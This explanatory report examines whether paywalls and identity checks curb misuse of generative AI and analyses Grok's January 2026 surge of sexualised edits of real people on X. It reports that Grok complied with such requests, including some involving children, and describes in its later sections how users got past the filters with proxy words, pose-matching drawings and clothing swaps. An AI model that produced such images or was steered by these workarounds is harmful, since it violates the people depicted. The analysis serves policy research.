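# Paywalls and identity checks as safeguards against the misuse of generative AI

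## What are paywalls and identity checks, and what are they meant to do?

On 9 January 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began responding to requests to alter photographs on the social network X with the message "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." Nolan reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) that xAI introduced the rule after an outcry over users who had made Grok undress real women and children in pictures.

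A paywall limits a feature to accounts that pay. AI companies also use identity verification, which checks that an account belongs to a particular real person, usually through a government ID and a live selfie. Both restrict who may use generative AI, the software that produces text, images, voices or video on request. Companies present both as safeguards against misuse, which ranges from fake nude pictures and cloned voices to help with hacking or biological weapons. The protection they give depends first on what the checks can establish about a user, which is often less than it appears.

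### From an email address to a job reference

The lightest check is email verification. A new user clicks a link or enters a code sent to their inbox. This shows that the user can open that inbox, but not who they are. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for federal agencies, such a sign-up would count as "no identity proofing" because nothing links the applicant to a specific living person. Anyone can open several more inboxes, each within minutes.

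A phone number is a little harder to get. The service texts a code to the number to tie the account to a real phone. The link is weak because vendors sell throwaway numbers for receiving these codes, typically for less than 30 US cents each, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The research behind that story tracked prices in every country for a year. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average code cost $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and photo ID rules apply. The researchers also tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts with purchased numbers. This worked 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The difference was largely because platforms can recognise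 and block virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, accepts neither internet phone numbers nor landlines, but it lets one number verify up to three accounts, according to its *Verify your phone number*.

Most paywalls rely on a payment card as their check. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has considered what a card proves as part of its work to keep children away from online pornography. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* accepts a valid credit card as evidence that someone is an adult, because British issuers must check that applicants are at least 18, but it does not accept a debit card. A footnote adds that having the details of a credit card does not show that the user is the cardholder. Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance*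 therefore says that services should also check ownership, for instance with a one-time passcode. A card shows that someone can pay, and it often leads back to a bank that knows its customer's name, which is presumably what people mean when they call paying users identifiable. But Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily supply false information and use temporary payment methods.

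Requiring a government ID with a live selfie is a much bigger step. NIST divides the process into three parts. Resolution picks out one unique individual among the people the service deals with. Validation confirms that the document is genuine and its details accurate. Verification confirms that the person presenting the document is the person to whom a government issued it. The selfie is used for verification, and software that tests for a live face makes it harder to use a photograph of somebody else. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, whose rules are typical, requires the user to have a physical passport, driving licence or identity card in hand and does not accept scans, screenshots or student cards. All of this happens over a phone or webcam, so it cannot reach NIST's highest level of assurance, which requires a trained agent to meet the applicant on site. Ofcom notes that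 people can obtain fake documents of varying sophistication. A check at enrolment also establishes only who holds the account, and somebody else may use it later.

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is the person named in the passport, but it cannot show whether that person should have the tool. Better cameras will not remove this limit. An organisation may use an identity check when it decides whether a person is suitable for a service, but NIST puts that decision outside the scope of its standard.

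Vetting checks an applicant's employer and purpose as well as their identity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how an AI lab could do this. The lab writes a policy on who should get a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used for both protection and harm, such as finding flaws in software. Applicants submit a statement of intended use. The lab then checks their ID, searches press reports and lists of known terrorists, and reads their past queries. After granting access, it monitors whether their requests still fit the stated use. Much of this comes from banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties to identify customers, judge their risk and monitor their activity.

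Providers check employers mostly through paperwork. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells companies to have ready their legal name, registered address, official business number and accurate information about their activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare this information with business and tax registers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar "business reality check" for buyers of computing power, but concedes that a shell company can hide the real activity. Vetting can therefore show that a stated purpose fits an organisation's records, but not what one employee will do with the access or who might steal that employee's password.

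The second problem gets worse as the reward for passing increases. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving AI hacking tools to defenders first, sorts users into access tiers that determine what each account may do. In its sample scheme, makers of operating systems and security products get nearly unrestricted use and may even automate clearly malicious operations. Smaller security firms and researchers may write demonstration attacks but not plan a campaign against a named target, and everyone else gets a version with the safeguards on. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that the favoured defenders become valuable targets.

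Paywalls and identity checks apply to the user, so they do not establish whether the person in an uploaded photograph has consented to its use. A subscriber with a genuine passport and a respectable employer can upload a colleague's holiday picture as easily as anyone else and use it to make a non-consensual sexual image, meaning a sexualised image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The checks do not establish the user's intent either. Vetting comes closest, but it covers only the purpose the user declares.

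### Four claimed effects

Companies and commentators credit these checks with four different effects, which are worth distinguishing because a check may achieve one without the others.

The simplest way paywalls and identity checks can deter misuse is by making accounts more expensive. Somebody who runs a thousand fake accounts needs a thousand verification codes or subscriptions, and Anton Dek, who co-led the University of Cambridge study, thinks expensive SIM cards probably reduce malicious activity in the countries that have them. NIST designed its lowest level of identity proofing to counter the same kind of attacker, who automates enrolment and repeats it at scale. A price per account is much less of a deterrent to someone who wants to humiliate one former partner, because that person needs only one account for an evening.

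An identity check can also exclude minors, users the company has already banned, and residents of countries the company does not serve. Anthropic's reasons for closing an account after verification include use by under-18s and sign-up from an unsupported location. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries it supports, and according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), it launched its organisation check after announcing that it would remove certain accounts from China and North Korea. This kind of exclusion works when the reason for it appears on the ID, as a date of birth does, but an ID does not show whether a user plans to blackmail somebody.

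Traceability, the ability to link a harmful output to a real person afterwards, is the effect most often claimed for the Grok paywall. According to TechSpot (2026), the presumed reasoning was that subscribers would not create anything they shouldn't because X could identify them. NIST also lists accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing how much water a dam releases, among the reasons to check identity. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) justifies stricter access to stronger models by arguing that someone identifiable should answer for their use, with a record of that use and a way to intervene. But having a user's name on file does little by itself. Someone has to notice the image, report it and persuade the company or the police to act, and by then the image exists. Ajder objected that the paywall's logic is "reactive".

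A check can exclude some people without making the rest traceable. For example, Ofcom accepts an age check in which the user's bank confirms that the customer is over 18 and shares nothing else, not even the date of birth. A website that uses this check can turn children away without knowing who its adult visitors are.

The final claim is that identity checks make bans last. A user banned only by email address can open a new account in a few minutes. If the company knows which person it has banned, that person needs someone else's face and identity documents to return. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mentions identity verification as a barrier to opening several accounts to get round restrictions. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation and warns that further attempts may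 lead to blocked access. Payment cards are less effective at enforcing bans, since many people own several.

### Restricting access and restricting outputs

All four effects concern who uses a system, whereas an output safeguard is a refusal, filter or block that stops a harmful result no matter who asks for it. The Frontier Model Forum puts refusal training and the scanning of inputs and outputs in one category, and user verification and tiers in another. A quick way to tell the two kinds of safeguard apart is to imagine the same request from a free account and from a paying, verified one. The company has restricted access if the answers differ, and the output if both users get a refusal.

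In August 2024, xAI offered an earlier Grok image tool only to paying X subscribers, without most of the guardrails usual in the industry. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* describes the flood of offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities that followed. The case shows that plenty of abuse can occur behind a paywall, but not how many more such pictures a free tool would have produced.

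Companies often introduce both kinds of restriction within days of each other, so a fall in abuse could be due to either. The two also interact. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can evade some automated filters by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. Limiting each person to one account makes the filters more effective, although the identity check itself doesn't block any output.

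In other cases, access control lets a company relax its filters. The same survey gives the hypothetical example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for work on vaccines. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A lab can give the public a version without the dangerous capability and give approved users separate, secured access to the full model. Or it can offer everyone the full model and check permission only when a request involves the dangerous capability, adding this check to the model's trained refusals. Either way, approved users can get more harmful material from the system than before, so the arrangement depends on the quality of the approval process.

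### Other reasons to charge or to ask for ID

Most of these checks would be useful to companies even if nobody misused their products. The obvious reason is revenue, which critics of the Grok paywall pointed to. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that xAI had turned making unlawful images into a "premium service", and Ashley St Clair, a commentator whom Grok users had targeted, told Nolan the paywall was "a money grab".

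Generating images also takes expensive computing power, and charging for it is one way to ration it. Before the paywall, X rationed the image features with daily limits but let users have them for free, according to Thomson in *Musk’s Grok limits image generation to paid users on X*. OpenAI openly uses payment to ration developers' use. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists five paid usage tiers, which customers unlock once they have spent $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Higher tiers have higher usage limits, but the spending needed to reach them is not evidence of a customer's good character.

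Identity checks can also make it harder to copy a model through distillation, in which a rival sends the model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of use or restricting access if this proves a plausible way to recreate a dangerous model. Such limits are easier to enforce when customers cannot open multiple accounts. When OpenAI began asking organisations for ID in April 2025, its stated aim was to reduce unsafe use, Singh (2025) reported. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research firm Forrester, gives a longer list of expected reasons, including blocking developers from hostile countries, enforcing rate limits, preventing theft of intellectual property, and linking real identities to harmful prompts that get past the filters. This list is an analyst's guess, though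 a plausible one.

Many of the other checks are meant to prevent fraud or comply with the law. Phone checks help Anthropic prevent spam as well as abuse, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* gives "compliance and security" as the reason for its requests. British law requires pornography services to check users' ages.

These motives don't discredit the checks, but a company's decision to keep one is poor evidence that it reduces abuse, because the check may benefit the company in other ways. The motives can also lead to worse design, since a company that wants revenue from a paywall has reason to let in as many people as possible, while keeping abusers out sometimes requires turning away a paying customer.

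### Less abuse, displaced abuse, shifted responsibility

Putting a risky feature behind a paywall or identity check may reduce abuse overall, because some people give up and fewer victims suffer. It may also displace the abuse to another tool, account or method. Abuse of the company's own product would fall in either case, so showing an overall reduction requires measuring harm elsewhere too. The alternatives include nudifiers, which are apps and sites built to turn photos of clothed people into nude or sexualised images, and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker knowing who they are. Displacement may be partial. If a hundred people lose access to a tool and sixty of them find another, the restriction has still prevented some abuse, provided that the sixty do no more harm than before.

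Paywalls and identity checks can shift responsibility from the company to its users, whether or not they change the amount of abuse. Once a company has every user's name and card on file, it can more easily treat a harmful image as the act of the customer who ordered it. Musk had already said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. St Clair saw the paywall as shifting responsibility in a way that placed "an undue burden on the victims", who would have to go to the police, and on the police, who would have to track down the users.

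## When would a price or an identity check deter an abuser?

A price or an identity check deters someone when it makes a harmful output cost them more than the output is worth to them. A short formula helps to show which parts of that cost each check can change. For one harmful output, such as a fake nude or a cloned voice message, the expected cost to the abuser is

c = m + qk + pL

Here m is the price per output, q is the chance that the output gets the account banned, and k is the cost of a replacement account. The chance of a penalty outside the platform, such as a fine or being fired, is p, and L is the loss the abuser would suffer from it. The abuser continues as long as the output is worth more to them than c. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

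### Bans only matter if somebody detects the abuse

Someone who makes 1,000 images a month on an $8 monthly subscription pays 0.8 cents per image. If each image carries a 1% chance of a ban and a new phone-verified account costs 30 cents, bans add an average of 0.3 cents per image.

If the company requires identity verification, and a banned user has to spend $50 to get past it under another name, bans add 50 cents to the cost of each image instead of 0.3 cents.

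When q is zero, neither kind of account adds to the cost of an image. Even if the company had every user's passport on file, an image would still cost 0.8 cents, because nobody would ever need a replacement account.

| Chance that an image leads to a ban | A 30-cent account adds | A $50 account adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nothing | nothing |
| 0.1% | 0.03 cents | 5 cents |
| 1% | 0.3 cents | 50 cents |
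| 10% | 3 cents | $5 |
| 100% | 30 cents | $50 |

An identity check makes a company's existing detection and enforcement more effective, but does little without them. Detection also achieves little when a banned user can cheaply buy another account. Even banning the account after every harmful image would add only 30 cents to the cost of each image.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends know-your-customer checks for AI because users who lose access for trying to get round the safeguards must then pass verification again. This can deter them as long as the company notices the attempts.

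A paywall has a similar effect because a banned subscriber has to buy another subscription. If each image carries a 1% chance of a ban, the $8 fee adds an average of 8 cents per image, ten times its effect as a simple price. This assumes that the user cannot get a refund or pay with a stolen card.

### What a replacement account costs

The advertised price of a fake account can overstate k, because one phone number may serve several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates from published verification prices that pricing each account separately overstates an abuser's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Under a rule like Anthropic's, which lets one number verify three accounts, a 30-cent number costs 10 cents per account. Allowing fewer accounts per number would raise the abuser's costs without raising them for someone who needs a single account. A company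 could also make sharing risky by banning every account attached to a number once one of them is misused.

Enforcement also changes k. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months. Prices fell by 30–40% while sellers exploited free internet phone services, until Google penalised verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most.

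Companies can raise k without charging anyone. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study communities whose members can change names for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers must "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a reputation, because anyone who abandons a bad name has to start again. An AI company can do something similar by giving new accounts low limits and strict filters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest keeping safeguards on recently created anonymous accounts and lifting them for business customers. Friedman and Resnick stress that making newcomers pay dues also burdens the honest ones.

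Their alternative is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer ensures that each person gets only one certificate per community, but the certificate does not reveal who the person is. This would make k very high without changing p, so a ban could last even though no one could trace the user.

### Penalties outside the platform

Traceability can raise p, the probability that an abuser is punished, but only by helping the police identify the culprit. Suppose one victim in five discovers the image, a quarter of those report it, the police pursue one report in ten, and half of the culprits they identify receive a penalty. If the police can identify an unverified user in one pursued case in five, p is 0.05%. If an ID check lets them identify nine in ten, p rises to 0.225%. With the penalty, L, at $1,000, the expected penalty per image rises from $0.50 to $2.25.

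That is a large increase, but if the police pursue no reports at all, p is zero with or without the check.

The formula gives a doubled chance of punishment the same weight as a doubled punishment. Criminologists have found that people do not respond this way. The certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of what follows, according to Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of the research. Nagin picks out five convincing studies of imprisonment:

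- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on offending.
- Two studies found no deterrent effect when young people reached the age at which adult courts take over.
- California's "three strikes" law went with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who already had two strikes, but the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.
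- In a randomised trial, an imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.

The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes mostly from policing. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In a randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols in high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

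A warning that offenders will face legal consequences, such as Musk's to Grok users, therefore probably does little unless users expect somebody to act on it. Even if users are sure to be caught, Nagin points out that being caught must also lead to something unpleasant, though not necessarily harsh. A ban that costs 30 cents to undo is hardly unpleasant enough to deter them.

Nagin also thinks that police deter crime mainly by being visible beforehand, and finds little evidence that better investigations afterwards add much. If the same holds online, keeping a user's name on file and checking it only after a complaint would deter less than a refusal or warning when the user makes the request. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot user cannot see a moderator the way a robber can see a police officer.

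How quickly the penalty arrives may matter too. A literature review from NSI (2024) ranks speed as less important than likelihood but more important than severity. Nagin is more cautious about speed because researchers have studied it much less and find it hard to measure.

### What the output is worth to the abuser

A very small price can end an activity that is profitable only in bulk, such as spam, whose senders work on tiny margins. A spam campaign is profitable as long as the profit from its sales exceeds the cost of delivering the emails. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked campaigns of more than 469 million emails. They cite an estimate of less than $80 for delivering a million emails. At a profit of $50 a sale, two sales would cover that cost. If each email cost one cent to send, the spammer would need 200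 sales.

But a price deters spammers only if they have to pay it themselves. One proposal was to make the sender's computer perform a demanding calculation for every email. According to Maleki and colleagues, Laurie and Clayton concluded that this would fail because spammers could use many hijacked machines. Any calculation demanding enough to stop them would also burden legitimate senders. Abusers can get past a paywall in much the same way, with stolen cards or hijacked subscriptions.

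To deter an abuser, the burden of a price or an identity check needs to outweigh only the abuser's gain, which may be far smaller than the harm. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. A small burden can therefore prevent much greater harm. But because harm and gain can differ so widely, the seriousness of an abuse is a poor guide to how easily a price will stop it.

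### When the abuser goes elsewhere

A second formula takes account of displacement. The net reduction in harm, as a share of the original total, is

s(1 − dw)

where s is the share of abuse stopped at the original tool, d is the share of that stopped abuse that moves elsewhere, and w is the harm of the substitute relative to the original.

Suppose a paywall stops half the abuse on an image generator, but 40% of the abuse it stops moves to another tool and does equal harm there. The net reduction is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%, although the company's own records would show a 50% drop.

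Suppose the other tool is three times as harmful, perhaps because it has no filters and produces more explicit pictures. The net reduction in harm is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 3), or −10%, so total harm rises by a tenth even though recorded abuse on the company's tool still falls by half. With a substitute this harmful, the paywall reduces total harm only if less than a third of the stopped abuse moves to it.

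Abusers who are deterred from using one service may switch to another, but the substitute can be less harmful. An image made in a private app may reach fewer people than one that a chatbot posts publicly on a social network. Some abusers may not switch at all. Nagin reports that intensive policing of high-crime spots did not push much crime into the surrounding streets, although switching websites takes far less effort than moving to another neighbourhood.

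### Four kinds of abuser

An impulsive joker values the picture at perhaps a few cents, so the $8 subscription is a serious obstacle to one who wants a single image. Many will give up without looking for another tool, so both s and 1 − d are high. The paywall does not deter a joker who already subscribes for other reasons, because the picture costs nothing extra. Having a name on file may not help much either, since people acting on impulse are unlikely to work out their chances of being caught.

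A repeat harasser may think an image of one particular person is worth far more than $8. If each image carries a 1% chance of a ban, someone who makes 20 in an evening has about an 18% chance of losing the account, which matters only if they want to use the service again.

Identity checks are most useful against harassers who return. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who faked an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her, and then to another. If the groups had shared a system that gave each person one identifier, her first exclusion could have kept her out of the rest. Traceability may also deter a harasser with a job and a reputation to lose. If the victim already suspects who is responsible, the company's records are useful mainly as proof.

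A profit-seeking fraudster will stop when they expect the next attempt to lose money. If one cloned-voice call in 1,000 brings in $2,000, each call is worth $2 on average, so a fraudster can afford a 1% chance of losing a $50 account, which adds 50 cents a call. A 10% chance would add $5 a call and wipe out the profit. If one scam message in 100,000 brings in $50, each message is worth only 0.05 cents, and even the subscription cost of 0.8 cents a message is too much. Prices therefore work better against mass, low-yield fraud than against targeted fraud. A fraudster who passes the identity check with someone else's documents also keeps the chance of being caught low, because the police will first look for the wrong person.

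A state-backed group has money, can obtain convincing documents, and may be protected from foreign police by its government, so m hardly matters, k is low and pL is close to zero. Dek told the University of Cambridge that state actors are hard to see in the market for fake accounts because they often use their own closed infrastructure, though Dek suspects they outsource some work to smaller sellers. An identity check does little more than delay these groups and provide some extra evidence for linking their accounts, so a company has to rely more on detecting what they do and on output safeguards.

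### What the formula leaves out

People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. A company that quietly bans many accounts could therefore deter fewer people than one that publicly bans a few. Even raising the perceived risk may not deter people. In one study in Nagin's review, young men put the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adult age, but the offending they reported showed no convincing change.

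Some users also lose more than others when they lose an account. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, argues that cheap, disposable identities let users abandon a damaged reputation and leave others to bear the consequences. Someone with years of saved work and a large following would lose much more than the price of a new account, while someone who opened an account last night to abuse another person would lose almost nothing.

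The parts of the formula can also affect one another. Banning a subscriber costs the company revenue, so it may tolerate more misuse from paying users than from free ones, in which case the paywall would raise m but lower q. Experienced abusers may also learn which requests lead to bans, which would lower q for the people who cause the most harm.

Finally, a price can encourage abuse as well as deter it. Subscribers may feel they have paid for the right to make whatever the tool will produce, or assume that the company wants them to use any feature it sells. If enough of them think this way, a paywall could reduce the number of users but increase how much each one abuses the tool.

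## Did charging for Grok's image tool reduce abuse on X?

The number of sexualised images that Grok posted publicly on X fell sharply in January 2026, within days of xAI's decision to charge for the feature. The paywall probably contributed, because the users it shut out had been making most of the images. But X began blocking sexualised edits at almost the same time, and nobody outside the company has separated the two effects.

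### The surge

Grok has its own account on X, and users can address it in a reply to anyone's post. In late December 2025, a single reply such as "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photograph was enough to make Grok post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else.

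*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December and rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, or about 35,000 a day, and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, or about 490,000 a day.

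Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexualised. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts, and Bloomberg published the result in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample. Conger and colleagues and AI Forensics also made estimates.

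| Who measured | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours of posts, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, 29 December–8 January | Sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
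| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The percentages differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children. The totals are harder to reconcile. Nolan reports that sexualised images made up 85% of Grok's output in Oh's analysis, which implies about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. The count that Conger and colleagues used averages more than 20,000 an hour. Either activity was unusually low on the days Oh studied, or Oh's program missed many posts.

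The estimate for children is also less certain than the overall one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These studies classified pictures by what they showed, so they would include a swimsuit picture that someone requested of themselves. Such pictures were probably a small minority. In its first report on Grok, AI Forensics found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok's account came from someone other than the author of the post they were replying to, although that figure includes replies that only asked Grok a question.

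The abuse was still growing shortly before the paywall. Each day, Oh also downloaded every image that Grok posted during one hour. NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* reports that Oh counted 6,659 sexualised images an hour on Monday 5 January and 7,751 on Wednesday 7 January, a rise of 16%.

### Two changes in one morning

Early on Friday 9 January, Grok's account began telling users that they needed a subscription to make or edit images. NBC News reviewed its replies that morning and found far fewer sexualized images. The Star Tribune's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* also described a noticeable decline that day.

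Even the fall on the first day may not be due to the paywall alone, because X may have added a filter at the same time. NBC News found that the Grok account also appeared to have largely stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people. X had not announced a new filter and did not explain what it had changed.

The paywall covered only one way of using Grok. The Verge found that an "Edit image" button still appeared on every picture on X's desktop site, and that phone app users could reach it by pressing and holding a picture. Grok also had a tab inside X, a separate app and a website, all open to people who did not pay. The Verge's reporters tried all three with free accounts, and Grok complied with requests that included a full "nudify". The website did not require a login, according to *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British group that investigates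 online abuse. A CIR staff member used the site to edit a childhood photograph of themselves so that they appeared in a bikini.

On 14 January, X announced that it was blocking all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that the same statement described paid-only access as an "extra layer of protection". X also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal.

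The block was an output safeguard, but a narrow one at first. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

### How much could the paywall have done?

The best before-and-after figures come from AI Forensics. Verified users, who on X are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. The paywall therefore largely restricted image-making through the reply account to paying subscribers, as intended. The increase in their share doesn't show that subscribers made more images, since it would have happened anyway once everyone else stopped.

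The 22% figure limits how far the paywall alone could have reduced the total. If unpaid users made 78% of the images, none of them subscribed or switched to another route, and subscribers carried on as before, the number of images would fall by 78%.

Abusive images would also fall by 78% only if non-paying users had made 78% of them. The paywall could have cut abusive images by at most 60% if subscribers had made 40% of them, or by at most 90% if subscribers had made 10%.

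Nobody has published how much of the abuse came from paying users, and the share could have been high or low. Because free use had daily limits, the heaviest users may already have been paying. St Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were verified. But a craze also attracts people who will join in when it's free, and most of them probably had no subscription.

Some of the people shut out will also have found another way to use the tool. Suppose there were 1,000 abusive images, 780 of them from unpaid users. If the people who made 10% of those 780 subscribed, and the people who made another 40% moved to the free app or edit button, only 390 images would disappear. Total abuse would fall by 39%, while abuse through the public Grok account would fall by 70%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much the free routes could matter.

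### What the falling share suggests

AI Forensics also found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to below 10% by 13–14 January. This is better evidence for a filter than for the paywall, because a filter that blocks sexualised images reduces their share, while a paywall that removes people regardless of what they ask for reduces the number of images but leaves the sexualised share unchanged.

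The paywall alone could have caused this drop only if, before the change, at most 10% of subscribers' images and at least 65% of unpaid users' images had shown people in minimal attire. That is arithmetically possible, but it fits poorly with St Clair's account and with the refusals that NBC News saw on 9 January. AI Forensics also interpreted the drop as a sign of new safeguards.

The effects of a paywall and a filter overlap, so it is difficult to work out how much each one reduced abuse, even with perfect data. The example below starts with 1,000 images, 530 of them sexualised. It assumes that subscribers and non-paying users made the same mix of images, that the paywall removed every non-paying user, and that the filter removed enough sexualised images to cut their share to 10%.

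| Restriction | Sexualised images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 470 |
| Paywall only | 117 | 103 |
| Filter only | 52 | 470 |
| Both | 11 | 103 |

The paywall prevents 413 sexualised images when there is no filter, but only 41 when a filter is already in place. Both numbers correctly measure the paywall's effect, because they compare it with different alternatives. The paywall also blocks 367 of the 470 other images, while the filter on its own blocks none of them.

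Other events complicate the real comparison. AI Forensics collected its first sample between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge, so the 53% figure may not describe the peak. By 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations, which may have made users more cautious. People may also have begun to lose interest, although Oh's rising counts suggest they had not done so by 7 January.

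X could answer much of this question by comparing its own records of hourly requests and images from paying and non-paying accounts before and after each change, but it has not published these figures.

### What paying users did next

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok after both changes. X had rejected their application for research data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so they used ten of their own accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and save the latest conversations. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041.

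The researchers used an AI model to find conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643. An annotator then read each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

Using a single annotator spared other people from looking at the material, but it makes the result depend on one person's judgement of what counts as intimate. In a trial with 200 conversations, three of the researchers agreed substantially but far from completely. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could also affect the result, since users or moderators may have deleted some of those pictures because they were abusive. If every missing picture had been abusive, the rate would rise to 5.8%.

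The 3% figure is not comparable with the 53% from late December because the two studies measured different things. AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal attire, regardless of who had asked for the picture or why, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for an intimate image. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the paywall and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. They also collected a capped number of conversations each day, so their study gives no estimate of the total number of abusive images.

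The study does give a good picture of who continued to request abusive images. Grok's account made images only for subscribers during the study, so these users should all have been paying customers, making public requests from accounts that X could link to a payment. Of the 19,998 users who asked for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed abusive case. Most of them had only one, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users accounted for 309, an average of 34 each, and the sample included only some of their requests.

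NBC News reports that on 4 January, X and Musk repeated that users who made illegal content would be permanently suspended. Some of the images in the study may have been legal, but those nine users' records suggest that an abusive request carried a low risk of a ban, and a paywall adds little deterrence when bans are rare.

According to the same figures, X would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) if it had banned each repeat requester after their first confirmed case. This assumes that X detected every case and that banned users did not return with new accounts.

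Users had also changed what they asked for. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, which X had named in its January announcement. Requests to make clothing more revealing appeared in 60.4% and requests for a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, with some conversations counted in more than one category. The study recorded only successful requests, so people may still have been asking for bikinis and failing to get them.

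According to Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz's *Grok Image Generation Governance Audit* (2026) found a similar pattern among 43 incidents, in which users replaced blocked words with proxy terms. Lefkowitz also argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. The 43 incidents can show how people got past the safeguards, but not how often they succeeded.

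By April, users had found ways to request sexualised images without describing them. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported that some submitted a photograph of a woman with a drawing of a stick figure with its legs spread, then asked Grok to match the pose. Others asked it to swap the clothes in two photographs or turn a still picture into a video. NBC News found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that Grok or its users had posted on X over the previous month. None that it found showed a naked woman or appeared to show a child, and Grok was refusing or ignoring many requests. Such posts seemed far less common on X than in January.

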